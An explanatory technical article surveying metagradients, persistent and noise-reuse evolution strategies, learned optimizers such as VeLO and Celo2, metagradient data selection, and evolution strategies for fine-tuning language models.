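Even when a training run isn't chaotic, a small change in a hyperparameter can also make the final loss change almost abruptly. Metz and colleagues used the loss (w − 4)(w − 3)w², which has a shallow dip at 0 and a deeper one near 3.6, and started at w = −1.2. They varied the momentum, the share of each step that the optimizer carries over into the next. With little momentum, the weight stops in the shallow dip, where the loss is 0, but slightly more carries it into the deeper dip, where the loss is about −3.1. After a few steps,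 the loss varies smoothly with the momentum, but as the run gets longer, it approaches a step function.

They saw similar behavior when they trained a small neural network for 40 steps at each of 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, keeping all the random choices the same. The runs began almost identically and ended with very different weights. They used Adam, the most common optimizer for neural networks, which scales each weight's step using running averages of its recent gradients. These learning rates are more than 100 times Adam's usual default of 0.001, so a well-tuned run may not behave this way.

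### Why short windows choose small steps

In an outer loop, truncating training into short windows can reverse the direction of the gradient. Metz and colleagues tuned Adam's learning rate for a small network trained for 10,000 steps to recognize handwritten digits, starting from 0.001, which was already close to the best value. With windows of 1,000 steps or more, the outer loop raised the learning rate and the loss fell, but with very short windows it lowered the rate and the loss rose. Gradients from windows at the start of a run pointed strongly toward a higher rate, while those from later windows pointed slightly toward a lower one, and the sum of the short-window gradients pointed away from the true gradient.

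A small example shows how this happens. Suppose the loss has a steep direction with curvature 1, where random batches of data add noise of standard deviation 1 to the gradient. It also has a shallow direction with curvature 0.01 and no noise, where the weight is still 10 units from the minimum. The run has so far used a learning rate of 0.5. We can calculate the expected loss if it continues at that rate or switches to a lower one:

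| Learning rate from now on | Loss after 10 steps | Loss after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.32 |

The lower rate soon averages out the noise in the steep direction, so it looks better over 10 steps. After 500 steps it is worse, because it has covered only 22% of the distance in the shallow direction. Wu and colleagues analyzed this effect in 2018 and named it short-horizon bias.

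Metz and colleagues trained their learned optimizer, a network with about 1,000 weights, on progressively longer windows, from 50 steps to 10,000. For each weight of the model being trained, the optimizer received the gradient, running averages of earlier gradients, the weight's current value and the step number, and it output a change to that weight. At first, the first-order estimate of the metagradient had a variance about five orders of magnitude lower than the evolution strategies (ES) estimate. As outer training went on, it became about 20 orders of magnitude worse, while the variance of the ES estimate stayed constant. Metz and colleagues combined the two estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its variance.

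The finished optimizer trained small image classifiers in less wall-clock time than Adam. It also beat Adam on most of 100 new tasks of the same kind, even though Metz and colleagues had tuned eight settings for Adam over about 100,000 training runs. Either estimator alone did worse than the mixture. Fixed windows of 10 or 100 steps also did poorly, and windows of 1,000 steps gave erratic results.

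### Persistent evolution strategies

Applying ES to complete training runs avoids truncation bias but allows only one outer update per run. Truncated ES allows an update after every window of K steps. It starts all copies of the model from the same state, perturbs each copy's settings, trains the copies for one window and compares their losses. This comparison leaves out how the settings affected the starting state, so the bias returns.

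The persistent ES of Vicol and colleagues removes the bias by letting each copy continue from its own state:

1. Start N copies of the inner training run, and give each one a running total ξ, initially zero.
2. Draw new noise ε for each copy, in pairs of opposite sign, and add it to that copy's ξ.
3. Train each copy for K more steps with the settings θ + ε, and record its loss L over those steps.
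4. Average ξL/σ² over the copies, where σ is the size of the noise, and move θ in the opposite direction.
5. Return to step 2. When the inner run is complete, restart the copies and set their totals back to zero.

The running total works because θ can be treated as a separate copy of the settings for each window, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, all with the same value. Changing θ changes every copy at once, so the full slope is the sum of the slopes with respect to each copy. The ES formula estimates the slope with respect to θ₁ as ε₁L/σ², the slope with respect to θ₂ as ε₂L/σ², and so on. These estimates add up to (ε₁ + ε₂ + …)L/σ², which is ξL/σ², where ξ is the running total.

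Suppose the loss in the second window is −3θ₁ + θ₂. The true slope is −2, because θ₁ and θ₂ change together. Truncated ES perturbs only θ₂ and gets +1, which has the wrong sign. Persistent ES multiplies the loss by the sum of the perturbations, ε₁ + ε₂. The ε₁ε₂ terms average to zero, which leaves −3 + 1 = −2.

Because θ changes during a run, each copy's state partly reflects earlier settings. Small outer steps limit the remaining error from this effect, known as hysteresis.

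Vicol and colleagues tested persistent ES on a synthetic problem in which a parameter's short-term effect is the opposite of its long-term effect. Truncated backpropagation moved the parameter in the wrong direction with windows of 1 or 10 steps, and needed windows of about 100 steps to move it in the right direction. Persistent ES, with 1,000 copies, learned almost as well as a method using the exact gradient. Persistent ES also found a good learning-rate schedule for a 5,000-step run from windows of only 10 steps, whereas truncated ES settled on a poor one. It could optimize validation accuracy (accuracy on data held out from training) directly, even though that objective is flat between jumps. On another network, it tuned 29 settings together, including the number of units in each layer, and beat random search with less computation.

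The weakness of persistent ES is its variance, because each new draw of noise adds to ξ. In a test on text prediction, the variance eventually rose in proportion to the number of windows. Backpropagating through only the latest window and including the resulting gradient in the estimate cut the variance by a factor of 10 to 100, but this requires a differentiable objective.

In 2023, two groups found a simpler remedy: draw the noise once at the start of the inner run and keep it until the end. In the example above, the estimate from a pair of copies has variance 24 under persistent ES but 8 when both windows use the same noise. *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single* (Vicol, Kolter and Swersky, 2023) showed that the variance then doesn't depend on the number of windows. On the synthetic problem, ES-Single worked with as few as four copies. It also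 did much better than persistent ES at training a learned optimizer over 5,000 steps in windows of 10. Persistent ES had slightly lower variance when a run had between 10 and 100 windows.

Li, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Variance-Reduced Gradient Estimation via Noise-Reuse in Online Evolution Strategies*, proved that, of all possible intervals for redrawing the noise, never redrawing it gives the lowest variance, provided that the difference in loss within each pair is linear in the noise. Their copies work at different points of the inner run, so one outer update samples many stages of training. For a learned optimizer with 1,762 weights and a 1,000-step inner run, each update used 200 inner steps in total. Persistent ES took five times as long to reach a loss that this method achieved early on, and ES on complete runs took nine times as long. Truncated ES did not reach that loss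 during the experiment, and every method based on backpropagation did worse than the ES methods.

### From VeLO to Celo2

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022), the largest attempt to train a general-purpose optimizer, ran every model to the end of its training for each ES estimate instead of using windows. This let it target the final loss directly. In VeLO's optimizer, an LSTM reads statistics about each block of the model's weights and uses them to generate a tiny network, which computes the change to each individual weight. This keeps the computation per weight low.

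The outer loop drew its tasks from a huge set of randomly generated training problems, including image classifiers, language models and other learned optimizers. It scaled each task's gradient to length 1 before averaging, to stop tasks with large losses from dominating. Each update used 10,000 to 40,000 tasks. The whole process ran on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips for about four weeks, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months.

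VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 small tasks in a benchmark, and more than four times as fast on about half of them. On over 85% of the tasks, a single VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 trials with a conventional optimizer. But it did worse on tasks unlike those it was trained on. It fell behind on models above about 500 million parameters and on runs longer than about 200,000 steps. With VeLO, an 8-billion-parameter language model trained unstably and did worse than with an untuned conventional optimizer, even though the VeLO run used batches four times as large. When VeLO was used to train the simulated Ant from ES gradients, the robot learned only to stand still.

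Independent tests were less favorable. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) compared VeLO with five conventional optimizers, all at their default settings, on four larger tasks and found that it was not faster overall. VeLO had the lowest training loss on only one task, predicting properties of molecules. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, its training loss was more than twice Adam's, although its validation loss was the lowest.

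Rezk and colleagues also disputed the claim that VeLO needs no tuning, because the user must tell it how many steps the run will last. When they set this number to 75% of the steps allowed, VeLO reached the target training loss on an advertising task but missed it on the molecular task. With the full number, it reached the target on the molecular task but missed it on the advertising task. They suggested that the original evaluation had used too few competing optimizers and too many tasks similar to VeLO's training tasks. Even the molecular result depends on the setup, since this was the only task of its kind on which VeLO's developers had found tuned Adam to be better.

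In *CELO2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained a small network for 4.5 hours on one GPU, whereas VeLO took 4,000 TPU-months, or nearly 3 million chip-hours. They used persistent ES with 50-step windows, on inner runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. They used only four kinds of inner task, all classifying images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels.

Moudgil and colleagues attribute Celo2's ability to handle larger models mainly to two restrictions. Celo2 rescales each update to a standard size, and the user chooses the learning rate. The network therefore learns the direction of an update but not its size. Celo2 also uses hand-designed components, including a step from the optimizer Muon that evens out an update across directions, and Adam for some of the weights. These components improved its performance, so the learned rule accounts for only part of the result.

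Celo2 trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a task about a million times larger than those it had learned from. It did better than VeLO and AdamW, a standard version of Adam, when the user could try seven learning rates, and it was competitive with Muon. On a 50,000-step ImageNet run, 25 times longer than any it had learned from, it reached VeLO's final validation loss in about half the steps. On Atari games, where VeLO's scores stalled at a low level, it matched AdamW.

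Even so, Moudgil and colleagues write that learned optimizers have seen "limited practical adoption". Large-scale training still often relies on Adam, and they hope learned optimizers will be used in the future to train foundation models (the large general-purpose models that others build on). A model with 1.3 billion parameters is also small compared with leading models.

### Changing the run until its metagradient works

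ES can train an optimizer with about a thousand weights, but it is a poor way to choose training data. If each of 270,000 examples has its own weight, a gradient estimate from one pair of ES runs has a relative variance of about 270,000, and each run is a complete training run. A metagradient gives the slopes for all the examples at once, so it is a better choice if those slopes are useful.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, found that the metagradients of ordinary training routines were often infinite and mostly unhelpful, so they modified the routine until small changes in its settings had smooth effects.

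They measured this property, which they call metasmoothness, with three training runs. The first uses the current settings z, the second z + hv and the third z + 2hv, where v is a random direction and h is a small number. For each weight i of the model, let aᵢ be its change from the first trained model to the second, let bᵢ be its change from the second to the third, and let dᵢ be the size of its total change, |aᵢ + bᵢ|. The score is

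S = Σ dᵢ sign(aᵢ) sign(bᵢ) / Σ dᵢ

The score rises when a weight keeps moving in the same direction and falls when it reverses. Suppose a model has three weights that change by 2 then 1, 1 then 1, and −3 then 1. Their total changes have sizes 3, 2 and 2, and only the last weight reverses, so the score is (3 + 2 − 2)/7 = 0.43.

The maximum score is 1. If training is so chaotic that the three runs end at unrelated weights, the score should be close to 0. This is because the second run's final value for each weight is equally likely to be the lowest, middle or highest of the three. If it is in the middle, the weight adds the distance between the lowest and highest values to the sum. If it is the lowest or highest, the weight subtracts the gap between the other two values. These two possible gaps add up to the distance between the lowest and highest values, so the contributions cancel on average.

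Engstrom and colleagues scored many ways of training a small image classifier for smoothness. The settings being tuned were changes to the pixels of 1,000 training images. Helpful modifications included widening the network, shrinking its final output, and normalizing signals before each nonlinear operation instead of after it. The smoothest routines were almost as accurate as the most accurate ones. A higher score also predicted that steps along the metagradient would change the model's loss more, even though the score is measured along only one direction from one starting point.

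The other obstacle was that the backward pass needs every training state, and storing them all takes too much memory. REPLAY, the group's algorithm, stores a few states and recomputes the others as needed. It divides the run into k segments, stores the state at the start of each, and repeats this on the last segment until it reaches one short enough to store completely. It then backpropagates through that segment, discards its states and moves to the previous one. For a run of T steps, REPLAY stores about k log_k(T) states and performs the training computation 1 + log_k(T) times. With T = 1,000 and k = 10, it stores about 30 states and performs the computation four times. Under Adam, one state of a model with 2 billion weights takes about 24 gigabytes at standard precision, so REPLAY would need about 0.7 terabytes instead of 24 terabytes.

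The recomputed states must match the originals, so the data order and all other random choices must stay fixed. Each training step contains a backward pass, and differentiating through that pass takes two to three times as many operations as the pass itself. One metagradient therefore takes much more computation than one training run, but far less than ES would need for hundreds of thousands of settings.

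To choose training data, Engstrom and colleagues started from a random selection and added a small adjustable weight for each example at one step of the run. They used the metagradient to estimate whether more of that example would raise or lower the final loss. Since an example can appear only a whole number of times, they picked a random fraction of the examples, then added one copy of those estimated to lower the loss and removed one copy of those estimated to raise it. They then retrained and repeated the process.

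On the smallest track of DataComp, a competition to select data for a model that links images and text, their method beat the previous best by about as much as that entry had beaten random data. They also chose examples for teaching Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, to follow instructions. The table compares their selection with using all the data and with LESS, an earlier selection method:

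| Training data | Score on reasoning tasks | Score on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| All 270,679 examples | 35.2% | 41.2% |
| Selected by LESS | 35.2% | 41.8% |
| Selected by metagradients | 36.7% | 42.5% |

These gains are modest, and the selection showed signs of overfitting because the method adjusted 270,679 counts to reduce the loss on only a few target examples.

Metagradients had a larger effect when the aim was to damage a model. Engstrom and colleagues cut an image classifier's accuracy from 92% to 78% by altering 2.5% of the training images, while the best earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point. They designed the altered images using a smooth training routine, but the images also reduced accuracy under an ordinary routine, from 92.8% to 82.6%. So a metagradient from a modified run can still be useful for the original one.

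Engstrom and colleagues also used metagradients to tune a learning-rate schedule. Implicit differentiation can't do this because it uses only the minimum, where the gradient is zero and the weights stay put whatever the learning rate is. REPLAY can because it follows the whole training path. Starting from a constant learning rate, 50 metagradient steps found a schedule as good as the best of more than 1,000 in a grid search. However, the metagradient steps must run one after another, while a grid search can run on many machines at once. Engstrom and colleagues advise against using the method for a few settings that people have already tuned thoroughly.

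### Learned rules for reinforcement learning

First-order metagradients have also produced a learning rule that beats hand-designed ones. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) introduced DiscoRL, which learns how an agent should update itself as it plays. Reinforcement learning methods usually compute targets for the agent's actions and predictions from hand-written formulas. In DiscoRL, a separate network outputs those targets, and the outer loop trains that network to increase agents' reward.

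The technique builds on earlier work by Xu and colleagues. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* explains that their method backpropagates through the agent's updates to find how each setting of the update rule affected the agent. Researchers first used it to tune individual parts of a rule, such as the discount on later rewards. DiscoRL applies it to the whole rule over a limited window of updates, so truncation bias could affect it too. An Atari game provides no derivatives, so DiscoRL still needs a zeroth-order estimate, based on noise in the actions, of how the agent's weights affect its reward.

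Disco57, the version that learned from 57 Atari games, scored 13.86 on those games, higher than earlier hand-designed rules, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). The score is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where 1 is human performance. Disco57 also worked in games it had not trained on.

This success doesn't settle whether first-order metagradients are better than ES for discovering such rules. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, noted a "severe lack of comparison" between the available approaches.

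## Fine-tuning language models with evolution strategies

Developers also use reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason. They take a model pretrained to predict text in a huge collection of documents and fine-tune it (train it further) on problems whose answers a program can check. The program usually gives a right answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. This reward has no useful slope with respect to the model's weights. The standard methods get around this by adding randomness to the model's answers. Since 2025, several groups have instead added noise to the weights, using evolution strategies (ES) on models with billions of parameters.

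### How GRPO learns from a pass/fail reward

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a separate rule picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Under this rule, the reward has a slope of zero, like a classifier's accuracy, except at isolated points where one token overtakes another and the rest of the answer can change completely.

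If the rule samples tokens according to their probabilities, the average reward varies smoothly with the weights. Backpropagation still can't compute the slope, because it can't pass through a random choice or the checking program. The score-function estimator can estimate the slope, as it can for a robot's actions, because it only needs to differentiate the probability of each sampled answer, which comes directly from the network.

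Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, builds on this estimator. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, often eight, and GRPO gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on the size of each update but uses the group's mean as a baseline, so it doesn't need a value function. It often adds a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of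 how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model.

GRPO therefore backpropagates only through the model's probabilities and, like ES, treats the reward as a black box. The main difference is that GRPO makes a random choice at every token, and an answer can have thousands of them. ES adds noise to the weights once for each copy of the model, and the copy can then answer greedily. As in robot control, the noise in an ES estimate depends on the number of parameters, not the number of steps, so a model with billions of weights seemed a poor candidate for ES.

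In 2023, Malladi and colleagues introduced MeZO, an early attempt at this scale. It estimates each update from two perturbed copies of the model and needs little more memory than running the model. Malladi and colleagues used it to train on examples with known answers, where backpropagation gives the gradient directly, so its main advantage was saving memory.

### Thirty copies of a large model

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned all the weights of models with up to 8 billion parameters on a puzzle called Countdown. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 17 from 49, 41 and 73 as 49 − (73 − 41). Each update has four steps:

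1. Make 30 copies of the model and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.001 to every weight.
2. Have each copy answer the training questions greedily, and record its average reward.
3. Subtract the mean of the 30 rewards from each one and divide by their standard deviation.
4. Multiply each copy's noise (scaled to standard deviation 1) by its standardized reward, average the 30 results, and add 0.0005 times that average to the original weights.

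Earlier ES work used a thousand or more copies for networks with at most a few million parameters. In their ICML 2026 presentation, Qiu and colleagues called it surprising that 30 were enough to fine-tune a language model. Their method also left out common improvements such as paired sampling and the Adam optimizer.

The table gives the percentage of Countdown test questions that each model answered correctly. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that, among other changes, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The first GRPO column shows the better result from two group sizes in a small open-source implementation, and the second shows results from VERL, a widely used training library.

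| Model | Before | ES | PPO | GRPO, small code base | GRPO, VERL | Dr. GRPO, VERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.1 | 14.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 13.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.7 | 37.3 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 27.8 | 31.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 10.0 | 60.5 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 37.8 | 43.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 31.2 | 66.8 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.4 | 16.8 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 13.9 |
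| Llama 3.2, 3B | 3.2 | 51.6 | 35.3 | 39.4 | 42.5 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 8.1 | 61.2 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 46.9 | 50.2 |

ES did best on all seven models, but its lead depends a lot on how well the competing method is implemented. On the smallest Qwen model, GRPO appears to fail in one implementation but nearly matches ES in the other. ES beat the best reinforcement learning result for each model by 0.9 to 16.7 percentage points.

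Qiu and colleagues also tuned the methods to different degrees. They used one ES setting for every model. For PPO and the small GRPO code base, they tried four combinations of learning rate and KL penalty per model and kept the best. They ran the VERL methods, the strongest competitors, at standard settings without tuning them for each model. Every method generated the same number of training answers, about 3 million.

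Results on wider tests were more modest. Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter math model with ES and compared it with three published models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning. Averaged over five math benchmarks, the original model scored 26.5%, three versions of the ES model scored between 45.6% and 48.3%, and the published models scored between 40.8% and 49.6%. ES and reinforcement learning roughly tied, but the comparison favored ES because Qiu and colleagues chose the three ES versions partly by their scores on the same benchmarks. ES also raised one model's accuracy on 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles from about 2% to almost 70%, and another's accuracy on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, from 0.2% to 29.5%. Qiu and colleagues reported no reinforcement learning results for either type of puzzle.

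### Noise that takes little memory

Running many perturbed copies of a large model is slow on a GPU. When a GPU answers many questions with one model, it reads each weight from memory once and uses it for all the questions. If every question goes to a different perturbed copy, the GPU has to read or generate a new set of weights for each question, and it spends most of its time moving data.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, avoid this with a method called EGGROLL. Instead of drawing an independent random number for every entry of a weight matrix W, they draw two random vectors, a and b, and use the matrix of their products, abᵀ, as the noise. For an input x, the perturbed layer computes

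(W + σabᵀ)x = Wx + σ(b · x)a

All the copies share the first term, and the second requires only taking a dot product and scaling a vector. If a = (1, 2), b = (3, −1) and x = (2, 1), then b · x = 5 and the noise adds σ times (5, 10) to the output. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, each copy needs 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. With billion-parameter models and large populations, EGGROLL trained over a hundred times faster than ordinary ES and reached up to 91% of the speed of just running the model.

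Each noise matrix has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single vector. The update isn't limited in the same way, because it adds up the noise matrices of many copies. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated how much accuracy this restriction loses. When the objective is close to linear, an estimate for a matrix with m rows and n columns has a relative variance of

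mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)/r

for each pair of copies, where r is the rank. The last term is the extra noise from using low rank. With r = 1 and a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, it increases the variance by only 0.1%. In training runs, rank eight gave no reliable improvement over rank one and took 12 to 25% longer per update. The size of the noise mattered much more. Raising σ from 0.001 to 0.004 cut the average reward of two small models by 70 to 100%. Kaya and Hashemi also constructed an objective on which the average rank-one update moves away from a maximum. That can't happen on a quadratic objective, and they found no sign of it in language models.

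An improved version of EGGROLL drops the paired sampling. Each copy of the model gets its own noise, and its baseline is the average score of the other copies. In the same 29 hours, a 14-billion-parameter model received about 523 updates on average instead of 200, and its accuracy on a set of 500 competition math problems reached 52.8%, compared with 44.7% for the original EGGROLL.

### When ES matches the ordinary gradient

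ES follows the gradient of a smoothed objective, which can differ greatly from the gradient of the original. Sarkar and colleagues proved that, for objectives that are smooth near the current weights, the difference disappears as the number of parameters d grows, provided that σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. This is because noise of size σ in each of d parameters moves the model a distance of about σ√d. If that distance doesn't shrink, the curvature of the objective can dominate the estimate.

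Take the objective

θ₁ + θ₁(θ₂² + θ₃² + … + θ_d²)/2

At zero, the objective's slope with respect to θ₁ is 1. Under noise, each squared term averages σ², so the slope of the smoothed objective is 1 + (d − 1)σ²/2. With 7 billion parameters, that is about 3,501 when σ = 0.001 and 1.0035 when σ = 0.000001.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, 1/√d is about 0.000012, and the noise that Qiu and colleagues used is more than 80 times larger. The theorem describes a limit, so it doesn't set an exact threshold for a particular model. With a pass/fail reward and greedy decoding, the ordinary gradient is zero almost everywhere, so matching it wouldn't help, and the noise has to be large enough to change some of the answers.

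### Pretraining a model made of integers

ES can also train networks that have no gradient. Sarkar and colleagues built a small recurrent language model whose weights are all 8-bit integers between −127 and 127, which chips can process very efficiently. The model's only nonlinearity is the clipping of results that fall outside the allowed range. Other methods train low-precision weights by using a substitute gradient, but ES only has to run the model.

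For each pair of copies with opposite noise, the training algorithm records only which one predicted the text better. It adds up these results for each weight and moves the weight up or down by one if the total passes a threshold. The largest run used 1,048,576 copies at a time on a single GPU.

The finished model needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of test text, compared with 8 for random guessing. A Transformer with the same depth and width, trained by backpropagation on equally large batches of text, needed 3.58. This is a weak baseline because Sarkar and colleagues used only 16 text sequences per step and trained the Transformer with plain stochastic gradient descent, although Transformers usually learn much better with Adam. Neither score is good. The decades-old compression program gzip needs about 2.9 bits per byte on a standard sample of Wikipedia, though that is different text.

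The largest ES run also took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the Transformer. The run shows that ES can train a language model from scratch without gradients, and that more computation can extract more from a fixed amount of text, but not that ES is an efficient way to pretrain.

The experiment also shows how much population size matters when a model starts from random weights. With only one pair of copies, as in MeZO, the model did much worse on the same text. By the usual rule for ES noise, the relative variance for a model of this size, about 4.9 million weights, is about 9 with half a million pairs and nearly 5 million with one pair.

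### Why 30 copies can be enough

By the same rule, 30 copies of a 7-billion-parameter model should give an almost useless estimate of the gradient, yet the models improve steadily. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that for every unit the update moves along the gradient, it moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions.

One possible explanation is that improvements are easy to find near a pretrained model. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, took Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, added noise of standard deviation 0.001 to their weights 1,000 times, and counted how often the result did better on a task. Larger models improved more often. The paper calls a neighborhood where improvements are easy to find a thicket. Most of the improved copies did better on one task but worse on others.

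RandOpt fine-tunes a language model by random guessing. It makes up to 5,000 randomly perturbed copies of the model, keeps the best 50 and has them vote on each answer. With the same training computation, it mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES when those methods gave a single answer. Much of this advantage came from voting. RandOpt did much worse with only its single best copy, and the other methods also improved when they could vote over 50 answers. RandOpt failed on GPT-2, an old model with about 0.1 billion parameters, and on models without pretraining.

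Some of the improvement is superficial. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, RandOpt corrected 12.3% of a 3-billion-parameter model's answers and put another 19.0% into the format that the checker expected. Much of GRPO's gain on the same test also came from formatting.

Thickets explain why ES makes progress at the start of training, but not why it keeps improving the model later. Dailey and colleagues compared all 30 perturbed copies with the unperturbed parent model throughout training. At first, a good share of the copies beat the parent. Later, in almost every round, none did, yet the parent kept improving. They saw this in two 7-billion-parameter models, a Qwen model and OLMo 2, and in a 60,000-parameter network that recognizes handwritten digits.

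In billions of dimensions, random perturbations all have almost exactly the same length, about σ√d. Moving that far in a random direction lowers a well-trained model's score by a similar amount each time. If the parent scores 70% and two perturbed copies score 58% and 62%, the second copy evidently moved in a better direction. Subtracting the mean reward removes the loss the copies share and keeps the difference between them.

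The update itself avoids most of that loss because it is much shorter than the perturbations. For an objective with total curvature C (the sum of its downward curvatures over all directions), the average losses are

loss of a single copy = σ²C/2

loss from the noise in the update = α²C/2N

where α is the step size and N is the number of copies. With Qiu and colleagues' settings, the second is 120 times smaller than the first. The useful part of the update doesn't shrink as N grows, because all the copies contribute to it in the same direction, while their irrelevant parts mostly cancel.

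The formula also shows why the number of parameters matters less than expected. The usual bound for ES assumes that the objective could be equally curved in every direction, which would make C proportional to d. If instead the slope along the gradient is 1 and only 1,000 directions have a curvature of 1, while the rest are flat, one update gains about 0.0005 and loses about 0.000004 to noise. If all 7 billion directions had a curvature of 1, the loss to noise would be about 29. Gan and Isola cite work by Liang and colleagues, who found that a small number of directions dominate the improvement in fine-tuning.

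Dailey and colleagues tested this account in several ways. The gain per update rose with population size up to about 30 copies and then leveled off, as the formula predicts once the noise is harmless. Moving toward only the best of the 30 copies, with the step scaled down to the usual size, improved the model, but less than combining all of them did. Perturbations a quarter of the usual size or smaller produced some copies that beat the parent, but slowed training. The reward is jagged at very small scales, so small perturbations mostly measure that roughness.

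These experiments support the curvature explanation better than the thicket explanation for most of the training run. They used a fixed set of training questions, which makes the effect stronger, and they don't show how many copies a harder task would need.

### Does ES make models forget?

Fine-tuning a model on one task can damage its other abilities, and the evidence is mixed on whether ES causes more or less of this damage than GRPO.

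Qiu and colleagues argue that ES preserves more of the original model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give shorter answers, rewarding it only for matching the length of the shortest correct answer. With a weak KL penalty or none, GRPO sometimes learned to produce short strings of meaningless symbols. ES never did, even without a penalty. At a similar reward of about 0.88, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.27 with ES and 1.38 with GRPO. ES was also more consistent across four runs, with a standard deviation in reward of 0.004, compared with 0.062 for GRPO.

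This test was very small, however, with two training questions and eight test questions, such as naming the capital of France. The KL divergence covered only the answers to the eight test questions, so it gives little evidence about whether the model could still write code or translate a long document.

The changes to the weights are more concerning. Nearly all of each ES update is random, so the weights take a random walk. After T updates, they should be about α√(Td/N) from where they started. For 500 updates to a 7-billion-parameter model, that distance is about 171, twice the length of one perturbation, while the useful movement is at most 0.25. Dailey and colleagues report that William Hoy and colleagues measured this drift in 2026 and found it within a few percent of the prediction. Hoy and colleagues concluded that ES and GRPO reach similar accuracy through geometrically different changes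 to the model. The weight changes in Qiu and colleagues' own Countdown runs were also hard to distinguish from a random walk.

Updates that harm the task being trained lower the reward, so later updates can correct them, but the reward doesn't reflect harm to the model's other abilities. Dailey and colleagues found that once a model had learned Sudoku, a perturbation of the usual size clearly lowered its Sudoku score. A model that learned Sudoku and was then trained on something else for hundreds of updates could therefore lose some of that skill through drift alone. Using more copies would reduce the drift, but cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many.

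### Accuracy and variety

Another question is whether ES keeps a model's answers varied. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. Reinforcement learning often improves pass@1 by making the model repeat its most reliable answer, so further attempts are less likely to succeed when the first one fails.

Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model directly for pass@4, scoring each copy of the model on groups of four answers. The number of different answers in each group rose during training. When they trained for pass@1 instead, the number fell toward one. So whether ES preserves variety depends heavily on the objective. Two papers from August 2026, by Ba and colleagues and by Hayes and colleagues, nevertheless argue that ES improves coverage, the range of problems a model can solve in several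 attempts. Ba and colleagues claim an advantage over GRPO.

Sarkar and colleagues say that pass@k is not differentiable, unlike pass@1, and so is hard to optimize with reinforcement learning. This overstates the difference. If a single answer is right with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and its slope with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 4, the slope is 2.9 at p = 0.1 and 0.004 at p = 0.9, so training for pass@4 puts far more weight on hard questions. A score-function method can use this slope too, if it gives rewards to groups of answers instead of scoring each answer separately as standard GRPO does. ES is simply more convenient, because one can change the score without deriving a new formula.

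### Where ES wins, ties and loses

ES has its clearest advantage on Countdown, where more than one research group has found it. Sarkar and colleagues tuned both EGGROLL and GRPO for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and ran each for eight hours on one GPU. EGGROLL reached 35% and GRPO 23%. Part of the reason is that EGGROLL has no backward pass, which left enough memory to generate 1,024 answers at once, compared with 64 for GRPO. The model was RWKV-7, a recurrent network whose memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text, so it leaves an unusual amount of room for extra copies. EGGROLL also beat GRPO on GSM8K with a larger version of the same model.

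Because EGGROLL uses less memory, Sarkar and colleagues could train a 14-billion-parameter model with it on hardware where GRPO with Adam didn't fit. After 12 hours on 32 GPUs, the model's accuracy had risen from 7% to 33% on the 2025 AIME, a difficult high-school math competition, and from 11% to 13% on another competition.

Evolution strategies and reinforcement learning perform about equally well on standard math training with ordinary transformers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with EGGROLL averaged 41.4% on five benchmarks, the same average another group had reported for reinforcement learning with a similar setup. However, EGGROLL scored 8.4 percentage points higher on one benchmark and 8.8 lower on another.

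ES performs worse than backpropagation when a good gradient is available, as in pretraining, where every token provides a smooth error signal. ES also needs a pretrained model that sometimes succeeds, because if every perturbed copy gets a reward of zero, there is nothing to learn from. GRPO has the same problem when every answer in a group is wrong.

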